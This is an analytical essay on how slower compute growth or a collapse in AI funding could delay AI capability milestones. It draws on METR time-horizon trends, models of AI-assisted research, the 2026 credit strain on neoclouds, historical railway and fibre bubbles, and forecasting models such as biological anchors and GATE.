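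Over such a wide range of compute, a straight line can fit a gently curved trend with a high R². The test also covers only half of the rule. It holds training methods fixed, so it can't show whether slower growth in experimental compute would slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive either.

### How long until models can do a month's work

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would need to lengthen it about tenfold to reach that, which takes 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, this takes 13.5 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months.

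Labs might keep hiring researchers even if compute growth slowed. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to the model, giving staff about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute one-third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%, and the wait in the example would be about 25 months.

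The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. Because of lead times, a cut in orders takes a year or more to have an effect, so a near milestone may still arrive almost on time.

| Horizon to reach, starting from 16 hours | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves now | Compute growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 15 months |
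| One working year (about 2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |

Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their rule to OpenAI's spending plans. They used the spending forecasts to 2030 that the press reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's compute would then grow at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because models reach that level later for a given task length, so more of the improvement has to come during the slow years.

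If returns to compute diminish, as the bending curve suggests, the delays would be even longer. AI would reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability seven years late, compared with two years late in the main projection.

OpenAI has since made larger plans. Under its target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, its compute would grow roughly 2.5-fold a year, down from about fourfold, so by the rule, horizons would grow about two-thirds as fast as before. A milestone that the old trend put in mid-2029 would then arrive in about 2031. OpenAI could reach it sooner by giving research a larger share of its machines.

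Recent progress suggests these dates are too late. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. Later that month, after revising its tasks, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If they kept doubling that fast, they would reach a working month in late 2027, so a slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone.

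The late 2027 date is rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which could make the date six months later or nine months earlier. AI with a month-long horizon may also be less capable than that suggests, because all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. As METR notes, doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over.

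### Faster progress after 2024

Doubling every 131 days is about 1.6 times as fast as the seven-month trend. Under the proportional rule, the growth rate of compute should have risen by the same factor, for example from fivefold a year to about 14-fold.

Frontier training compute shows no sign of such a large rise, and OpenAI's available compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders know less about how much compute labs use for experiments, but that amount can't grow faster than a lab's total compute for long.

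The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 probably contributed to the faster progress. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures of capability, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

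Labs made several changes at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Models used more compute when answering, and labs relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so labs could expand it much faster than their total compute, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large part of training. If this rapid expansion explains the acceleration, progress should slow again even if compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

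A burst of spending could also explain part of the apparent acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos may have needed an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. That would fit the proportional rule, but one model is very little evidence.

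Benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its staff's research tasks to show that time horizons at 80% reliability grew far more slowly on those tasks from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Benchmark tasks are less messy than real research. They need answers that a computer can grade, and labs can train models on similar tasks.

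### Research without more chips

The proportional rule excludes software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. If experimental compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall towards zero, no matter how many AI researchers a lab had.

Many people in the field expect something like this because machine learning is an experimental science. Researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work, and testing them takes compute. The tests also need more compute as the easy discoveries run out.

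Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection using a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery:

pace of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ measures how well labour can substitute for compute. At zero, more labour always helps. When ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labour can only speed up progress to a certain limit. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, which would cap algorithmic progress at six times its current pace.

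| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no maximum |

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The estimates from other industries are based on changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to machinery, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Unlike a factory, an AI lab can reduce the computing each experiment needs, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips.

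Small experiments may not reveal what works in the largest models. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run. This is a good point, but the number of AI researchers also rose greatly over that decade, which could have hidden the effect of fewer large experiments.

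Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Its view of ρ relies heavily on judgement and conversations with AI researchers about how fast progress could possibly go. Experience so far can't settle the value of ρ. In the table, ten times the labour makes progress between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast for every value of ρ, so the competing views would be hard to tell apart until labour had grown much further.

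### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

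If METR is right, horizon growth has already stopped tracking compute growth at one leading lab. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help rival developers.

The remaining evidence is mixed. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. That explanation fails only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may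 have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the report.

Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour had to rise perhaps tenfold by October. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak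 evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so a lab has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress if its research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if its research compute also doubled. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after counting the growth in research compute.

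Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because research compute also includes experiments. Anthropic's spending on compute grew very fast in 2026, but much of that compute served customers, and the published figures don't show how much went to experiments. If he is right, slower compute growth would still slow a lab whose researchers get a lot of help from AI.

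### When AI does more of the research

AI could in principle make up for slower compute growth, but it would have to keep making researchers more productive. The weights in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix allow a rough calculation. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year while a lab's staff kept growing 1.6-fold, AI would have to multiply the staff's effective labour about 5.3-fold every year, or double it every five months, to keep horizons growing at the old rate.

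Anthropic's staff reported gains about that fast in 2026, when their estimate reached 12-fold, double what they had reported a few months earlier. But self-reports are weak evidence, and AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. A lab short of compute would have to choose between running more of these systems and letting them run more experiments.

The proportional rule could fail badly if better models keep speeding up research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between an AI that can do all of a lab's coding and one that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In this model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but with the same compute, the final AI makes research ten times as fast as the first one does. If total compute doubles every six months, the whole period lasts about 18 months, and the second half of the progress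 takes about three months.

The same equation gives about 22 months if compute growth is halved from the start, and about 31 if compute is frozen. Under the proportional rule, halving compute growth would turn the 18 months into 36. The equation's figures depend on an assumed speed-up that nobody has observed, and they start from an AI that can already replace a lab's programmers.

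## What a collapse in funding would do

A "crash" in AI could mean that share prices fall, lenders stop lending, or customers stop buying. These often happen together, but they affect AI progress differently.

A fall in share prices hurts companies like OpenAI that sell shares to cover their losses, but it doesn't take away money a company has already raised. If lenders pull back, neoclouds and other indebted builders can't buy chips even when customers are waiting for them. A fall in demand is the most dangerous of the three, because it reduces everyone's revenue and gives lenders and shareholders a reason to withdraw.

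| Event | What stops first | Who suffers first | Rent for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall | sales of new shares | loss-making labs and startups | changes little |
| Lenders pull back | borrowing for chips and buildings | neoclouds, Oracle | rises, because fewer new chips arrive |
| Demand falls | income from customers | the whole industry | falls, because chips stand idle |

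Rental prices for AI chips help distinguish a credit shortage from a fall in demand. They also affect research, because a lab that still has money can train models more cheaply when other customers leave and prices fall.

How much a collapse in funding would delay AI progress depends on how far spending on chips falls and for how long. Suppose the recent trend continues through 2026, so that the world's stock of AI compute reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, including 33 million added that year. Suppose also that each dollar keeps buying 49% more compute every year and that nobody scraps any chips.

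| Chip spending from January 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2028 | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trend | 136 million | 342 million | none |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 102 million | 175 million | 9 months |
| Halves and stays there | 78 million | 114 million | 14 months |
| Stops | 53 million | 53 million | 24 months |

If the hyperscalers lost access to outside money, their spending would stay roughly flat, because their operating cash flow nearly covered their capex in the first nine months of 2026. Spending would probably halve only if demand fell too. The real delays would be somewhat shorter, since companies would still receive chips they had already ordered and chip prices would fall if buyers disappeared.

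### Arguments about how much a crash would matter

Todd argued in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would modestly delay transformative AI, perhaps by a couple of years if prices halved. Startups without revenue, for example, might fail because they couldn't raise money.

A reader of his blog replied that AI depends on investment far more than most technologies do. Compute and algorithms improve exponentially because the money and the number of researchers also grow exponentially, and a crash would break both trends. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, which wasn't held back by a shortage of money, since Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

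Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought investment could hold up even if share prices crashed, because the hyperscalers' income doesn't rise and fall much with the economy. He added that this had become less likely since he first wrote, because builders now relied more on debt. He also said past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have brought investors back by then. This persuaded the reader that a downward spiral was less likely.

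Chips already on order give the industry time, but they don't make up for the chips that companies stop ordering. In the earlier example of a cloud company that halved its orders, compute was on schedule after one year but 11 months late after three years. Todd's answer therefore depends on whether the models released in the meantime impress customers, which they don't always do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had a sluggish debut in late 2026, which contributed to the stall in the company's revenue, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

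Others expect something closer to an AI winter, a period when funding and interest in AI dry up. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay by a critic of the labs, argues that a crash would leave the labs short of money and make it easier for campaigners to restrict them. One commenter described a spiral in which model progress slows, investors withdraw, labs cut costs and progress slows further.

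Whether the spiral ends depends on how strongly investors react to slower AI progress. Suppose they withdraw $100 billion, progress slows, and they withdraw another $50 billion, then $25 billion, and so on. The total loss would approach $200 billion. If each withdrawal were as large as the one before, the spiral would continue until the money ran out. Nobody has measured how strong this reaction is for AI. Revenue should weaken it, because customers keep paying for useful models even when the next one disappoints.

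Another commenter on the essay thought that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies. A lab can cut its training and research at short notice, whereas a cloud company needs years of rent to recover the cost of a data centre. This is a good argument that the labs would survive, but a weaker one that AI would keep improving, because cutting research slows a lab's progress.

### Railways and fibre

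American railway companies borrowed heavily to build track before the financial panic of 1873, which Noahpinion blames for a decade-long depression. They added about 7,400 miles of track in 1871 but only about 1,700 in 1875, and they didn't pass the 1871 figure until 1881. The network kept growing throughout, but after growing by about a third in the three years before the panic, it took seven years to grow by another third.

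AI compute could follow the same pattern and keep growing, but more slowly, at least at first. The two booms are similar in size. Noahpinion cites an estimate that AI investment is 3.63% of American economic output, compared with 2.24% for the railways, but other estimates put railway spending at 5.4% in its peak year.

British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, when companies underestimated their costs and overestimated how quickly they would earn income. Yet almost all the lines stayed in use, because fares and freight covered their running costs. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, makes this point in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*

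Existing AI chips would probably keep running because renting them out would still bring in more than it costs to run them. An H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-year contract in March 2026 brought in $2.35 an hour, so rental prices would have to fall by about 95% before they failed to cover the electricity. Staff, repairs and rent on the building raise the break-even price, but a bankrupt owner's lenders would still rather have the chips running than idle.

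But chips don't last as long as railways. If companies bought no AI chips after 2026 and every chip worked for five years, 46 million H100-equivalents would still be working at the end of 2029, because most of the stock would have been nearly new when purchases stopped. The total would fall to 33 million a year later and to zero by the end of 2031.

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Several went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. The cable was still there when traffic caught up. Much of the cost had gone into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades and allow companies to replace the fibre cheaply.

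A similar mistake with AI chips would leave behind much less of value. Suppose a company expects demand to grow tenfold each year for two years and builds 100 times the capacity it now needs, but demand only doubles each year. Demand would take 6.6 years to fill that capacity. If chips kept improving at their recent pace, new ones would by then do about 14 times as much computing per dollar, and many of the old ones would have failed.

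Some experts quoted by Transformer doubt that AI data centres count as infrastructure at all. The economist Carlotta Perez compares them to expensive steel plants, because they make a product rather than connect people to markets. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School says they are badly suited to storage and other ordinary work, and often too far from users to respond quickly. A reader objected that distance matters little for chatbots. A signal crosses the United States and returns in under a tenth of a second, while ChatGPT took about half a second to start answering.

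This specialisation is bad for investors and the wider economy, but it matters less for AI progress because the developers who survived a crash would want these machines.

Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the internet bubble burst, but the company survived and its sales kept growing. It had borrowed nearly $700 million in early 2000, just before investors lost interest. The crash did discourage people from entering computer science. The share of new American undergraduates who planned to study it fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2004. This supports the claim that a crash in AI funding would reduce the supply of researchers, though the effect would take years to reach the labs.

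### AI winters and the fall of 2022

AI research has lost much of its funding twice before. In the mid-1970s, the British government cut most of its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the American military's research agency also made cuts. In the late 1980s, companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed.

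AI research continued on smaller budgets during past AI winters. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits. Researchers could do important work on a single computer then, so they needed far less money than a frontier lab does now. A winter today could therefore do more damage to research. On the other hand, AI had few paying customers then and depended on a few government agencies, so its funding may have been less secure than it is now.

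The AI winters are also poor evidence that a loss of funding slows AI progress. Funders left largely because the technology had disappointed them, so progress might have been slow even if they had stayed.

2022 is a cleaner test, because share prices fell while the technology was improving. At their lowest that year, Nvidia's shares were more than 60% below their January price. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August and released ChatGPT in November. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, but it increased its capex from about $19 billion to $32 billion. It cut capex to $28 billion in 2023, after shareholders complained about its spending.

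Nvidia's customers mostly paid with their own cash in 2022. That year's experience shows that a fall in share prices alone need not slow AI progress, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if lenders withdrew.

### The credit strain of autumn 2026

AI shares fell on 8 October 2026 after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed, according to Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Within a week, investors were also selling the bonds of CoreWeave, the largest listed neocloud.

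CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more, borrows to fill them with chips and rents the chips out on shorter contracts. If its customers leave early, it still has to pay rent on the data centres. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on capital expenditure and generated $5.6 billion of operating cash flow, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). It therefore had to find about three-quarters of the money elsewhere.

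CoreWeave's five-year bonds yielded about 10% in July and 15% by mid-October, Hindustan Times reported. On 25 November they sold for 74 cents on the dollar and yielded 17.9%, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026).

Investors can also buy insurance against a default, called a credit default swap. Its price gives a rough estimate of the chance that a company will fail to pay:

chance of default ≈ 1 − e^(−yearly premium × years ÷ share of the money lost)

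In late November, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost 13.14% of the insured amount per year. Under the usual assumption that lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a chance of default within five years of 1 − e^(−0.1314 × 5 ÷ 0.6), or about 67%. The table applies the same formula to other borrowers, using prices from *KI-Schulden*.

| Borrower | Yearly cost of insuring $1 million of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
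|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $131,400 | 67% |
| SoftBank | $50,100 | 34% |
| Oracle | $35,600 | 26% |
| Alphabet | $9,370 | 8% |

These percentages are too high to use as forecasts. Sellers of insurance charge extra for taking on risk, and a few trades can move the price. Protos reported that users of Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance of CoreWeave going bankrupt by 2029 at 28%, but that leaves out defaults without bankruptcy. Insurance prices are more useful for comparing companies. Insurance against a SoftBank default had cost less than $27,000 at the start of the year, so investors had become much more worried about SoftBank too.

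Lenders grew more demanding, mostly with weak borrowers. The extra interest on risky AI debt rose by more than 50% in six months, according to a Barclays estimate in The Business Times. Some of Oracle's $38 billion of loans for its Texas and Wisconsin sites sold for 90 cents on the dollar or less. The extra interest on Oracle's bonds rose by 1.78 percentage points in three months, compared with 0.15 points for four large cloud rivals, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a December article on the German site aktiencheck.de.

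Even CoreWeave could still borrow if it offered good security. In early December it arranged a six-year loan of about $4.35 billion to buy chips for a contract with Meta. Lenders offered more than $10 billion, and CoreWeave paid about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, a quarter of a point less than the two sides had discussed earlier, according to a second aktiencheck.de article with the same title, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. On the same days, buyers of its ordinary bonds were demanding yields of 16% to 18%. The lenders were relying on the chips and on Meta's payments, so they were still willing to finance AI computing.

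After Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, neocloud shares fell because investors doubted that Nvidia would keep funding its customers at the same pace, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026).

### Whether companies cut their plans

The largest builders hardly changed their plans. In January, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned at least $640 billion of capex for the year, by Fitzgerald's count. By July they had raised that to $720–745 billion, and in October the range was $720–740 billion. According to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, Microsoft's small cut reflected late deliveries, and the company expects its capex to speed up in the first half of 2027.

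Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount on 29 October, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value, after the company stood by its plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reported that Alphabet expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, though its finance chief promised only a large increase.

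CoreWeave spent more as the price of its bonds fell. Its capital spending rose from $9.4 billion in the second quarter to $14.5 billion in the third, and on 10 November it raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year by $2 billion, to $37 billion, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). Customers had signed contracts for $132.5 billion of future business, up from $104 billion three months earlier.

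Most of these plans date from late October or early November, so they can't show how companies responded to the worst of the strain. Nvidia's large orders from its own suppliers have the same limitation. A cut would probably appear first in companies' budgets for 2027.

SoftBank reserved gas turbines to power data centres and paid about $9.5 billion in advance, then cancelled nearly 30% of its reservations and orders, according to 王. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) reported that SoftBank lost ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion), including ¥457.0 billion in advance payments that it couldn't get back.

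The cancellation looks more like a correction of excess orders than a retreat from AI. SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines, about 50% more than it needed, according to UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*. One energy executive said SoftBank had to over-order to get turbines sooner. Cancelling 30% leaves about 9.1 gigawatts, close to what SoftBank's subsidiary would need for the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant it announced in February.

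Other buyers will probably take the turbines. JPMorgan expected the world to order about 120 gigawatts of them in 2026, while factories can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. SoftBank's cancellation may therefore have moved a few gigawatts to other projects, some of which may be unrelated to AI.

The problem by the end of October was probably credit rather than demand, because rents had risen sharply since January and sales at the big cloud companies were growing quickly. The evidence from December is more worrying. When investors learned on 4 December that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on memory makers, fell 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Total demand might still be growing if OpenAI is losing customers to Anthropic and other rivals. If Anthropic's sales stalled as well, a fall in demand would be much harder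 to rule out.

### Who could replace the lost money

If lenders abandoned the neoclouds, richer companies could take over much of their building. Microsoft's free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the third quarter was more than CoreWeave's capex. CoreWeave's planned spending for 2026 is only about 5% of what the five hyperscalers would spend at their recent pace. Customers that need the capacity also have a reason to help fund it. CNA reported that CoreWeave expected $9 billion in deposits and advance payments from customers in the three months after its November results.

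The hyperscalers couldn't replace all the other builders at once. By the autumn, every hyperscaler except Microsoft was short of cash, and Oracle's projects are much larger than CoreWeave's. A fall in demand would also make them less willing to build.

The two leading labs have reserves. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November, during the strain. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, though some of that may be in assets it can't spend. If it were all cash, it would last nearly three years at the $45 billion a year that OpenAI was using in 2026, but little more than a year if its cash use doubled annually. A lab also can't use its savings to finish a data centre when the partner building it has lost its lenders.

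If a lab ran out of money, a larger company might take it over, as Microsoft could with OpenAI or Amazon with Anthropic. The new owner would keep the researchers and models but might not want to continue multiplying their budget.

Governments could also provide funding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American labs would turn to defence contracts after a crash. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were worth up to $200 million each. Together they would pay for less than half a day of the hyperscalers' capex, so governments would have to spend far more to replace private money. They might do so if they saw AI as essential to national security.

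Chatham House thinks China would cope better, because its AI companies get money from the state as well as private investors and sell cheaper models. But more funding would not get Chinese labs many more of Nvidia's best chips while American export rules remain in force.

Bankruptcies could also make compute cheaper. Suppose a neocloud bought a chip for $30,000, and after it goes bankrupt its lenders sell the chip for $10,000. If interest and loss of value come to 30% of the purchase price each year, they cost the new owner $3,000 a year instead of $9,000, so it can charge much less and still make a profit. Transformer suggests that companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute this way and even speed up their research.

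Prices would fall that far only if demand fell too. When credit is scarce but demand holds up, existing machines become more valuable, as an investor at the asset manager Janus Henderson told the New York Times.

Buying used chips cheaply can give one lab much more compute without increasing the world's total. If two labs had equal compute and one failed, the survivor could double its compute by taking over the other's chips, which is six months of growth for a lab whose compute quadruples every year. The extra compute could also let researchers try ideas that a busy lab would not have had room for. But labs that bought old chips would order fewer new ones, so chipmakers would have less money for new factories and designs just as the old machines were wearing out.

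## Whether the effects are large enough to change a forecast

A funding collapse could set AI companies back by a year or two. That delay would matter a great deal to investors and governments, but it may matter much less to a forecaster whose estimate already spans several decades. Forecasters should adjust for funding only if the size of the shift it could cause, multiplied by the probability of that shift, is large compared with the forecast's existing uncertainty.

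Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a collapse that would delay some milestone by 15 months. The expected delay is 0.2 × 15 = 3 months. That makes almost no difference to a forecast that the milestone will probably arrive between 2028 and 2040, but it matters if the range is only a year wide.

Forecasters usually quote a median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Unlikely delays, even very long ones, move the median only a little. A 20% chance that a collapse postpones the milestone by a century adds 20 years to the average date. But it moves the median only to what used to be the 62.5th percentile, because half of the total probability now has to come from the 80% of cases without that delay (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). Money may therefore mainly affect the latest dates that a forecaster considers plausible.

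### How forecasting models treat spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. To estimate when somebody would pay for that much compute, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double about every two years until 2040.

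Cotra based her estimate of future spending on what a large technology company could afford. The richest had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth about ten times that, and she thought they could borrow up to half their market value. By 2040, such a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build transformative AI, including $100 billion on the final training run. She expected spending to level off eventually at about 1% of the largest country's GDP, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

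Share prices affect this forecast by changing how much companies can borrow. When technology shares fell in 2022, Cotra thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become a little less likely. But in the same update she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, so other considerations easily outweighed the fall in share prices.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar tried different assumptions in Cotra's model, taken from superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's model. Over 25 years, spending would grow about 8-fold at the superforecasters' rate and about 1,000-fold at Cotra's.

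With the superforecasters' estimates for spending, chip prices and algorithms, the model's median moved from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar found that growth in spending was the biggest reason for the difference. But the superforecasters' spending estimates were much too low. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and a run had already cost more than that by 2023. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was closer, at about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4.

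The Direct Approach, a 2023 model from Epoch AI, extrapolates spending from past growth. It starts with $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and multiplies this by roughly 2.5 to 3.5 every year, until spending approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is a share of world output, with an 80% range equivalent to about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084.

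Epoch AI reports no test of how slower spending growth would affect this median, but simple arithmetic shows how much it could delay the date when spending reaches its ceiling. If the ceiling is $165 billion, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, spending would reach it between about 2029 and 2032. The slower growth of 34% to 91% a year that the model used before October 2023 would delay this to between about 2035 and 2050.

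Tom Davidson's 2022 takeoff model also models the economic causes of investment. It originally gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), updating the model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. The update changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from investment.

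*GATE* (2025) also explains spending instead of assuming it. In this model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, aiming to maximise consumption over time. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all their work would justify enormous investment long before it earned anything.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. This figure is hard to believe. It is 34 times the five hyperscalers' annualized capex in the first nine months of 2026. Assuming that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research barely changed the result. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced the best level to about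 15% of world output, which is still far above actual investment.

Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence that GATE omits whatever holds real investors back. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, described a similar figure as unrealistic and advised against using the results as precise predictions. The model replaces lenders and shareholders with a planner, so it can't show what a credit crunch would do. Even with that much investment, GATE's date for AGI is 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

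The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from METR's time horizons and adjusts the trend for changes in compute, staff and AI's own contribution to research. Its forecasters choose the path of compute themselves. The *Compute Forecast* for their April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold and the company's share of it 1.5-fold.

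By December 2025, the group had pushed back its estimate for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a lab's best programmers, by about five years. About one of those years came from slower expected growth in compute and staff together, and about two came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

### A two-year freeze in spending

Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new compute sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The hyperscalers' capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year, which leaves about 1.47-fold a year from growth in compute per dollar. This split is approximate because capex includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and other companies buy AI chips too.

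If spending stopped growing, new compute would grow only 1.47-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is 42% of the old growth rate:

ln 1.47 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.42

If capabilities grow in proportion to compute, two years of frozen spending would bring 0.84 years of ordinary progress, so the freeze would delay progress by about 1.16 years, or 14 months. The table shows how the delay changes under other assumptions.

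| Assumption | Delay from a two-year freeze |
|---|---|
| Capabilities follow sales of new compute | 14 months |
| Capabilities follow the installed stock of chips | 9 months when the freeze ends, 13 months two years later |
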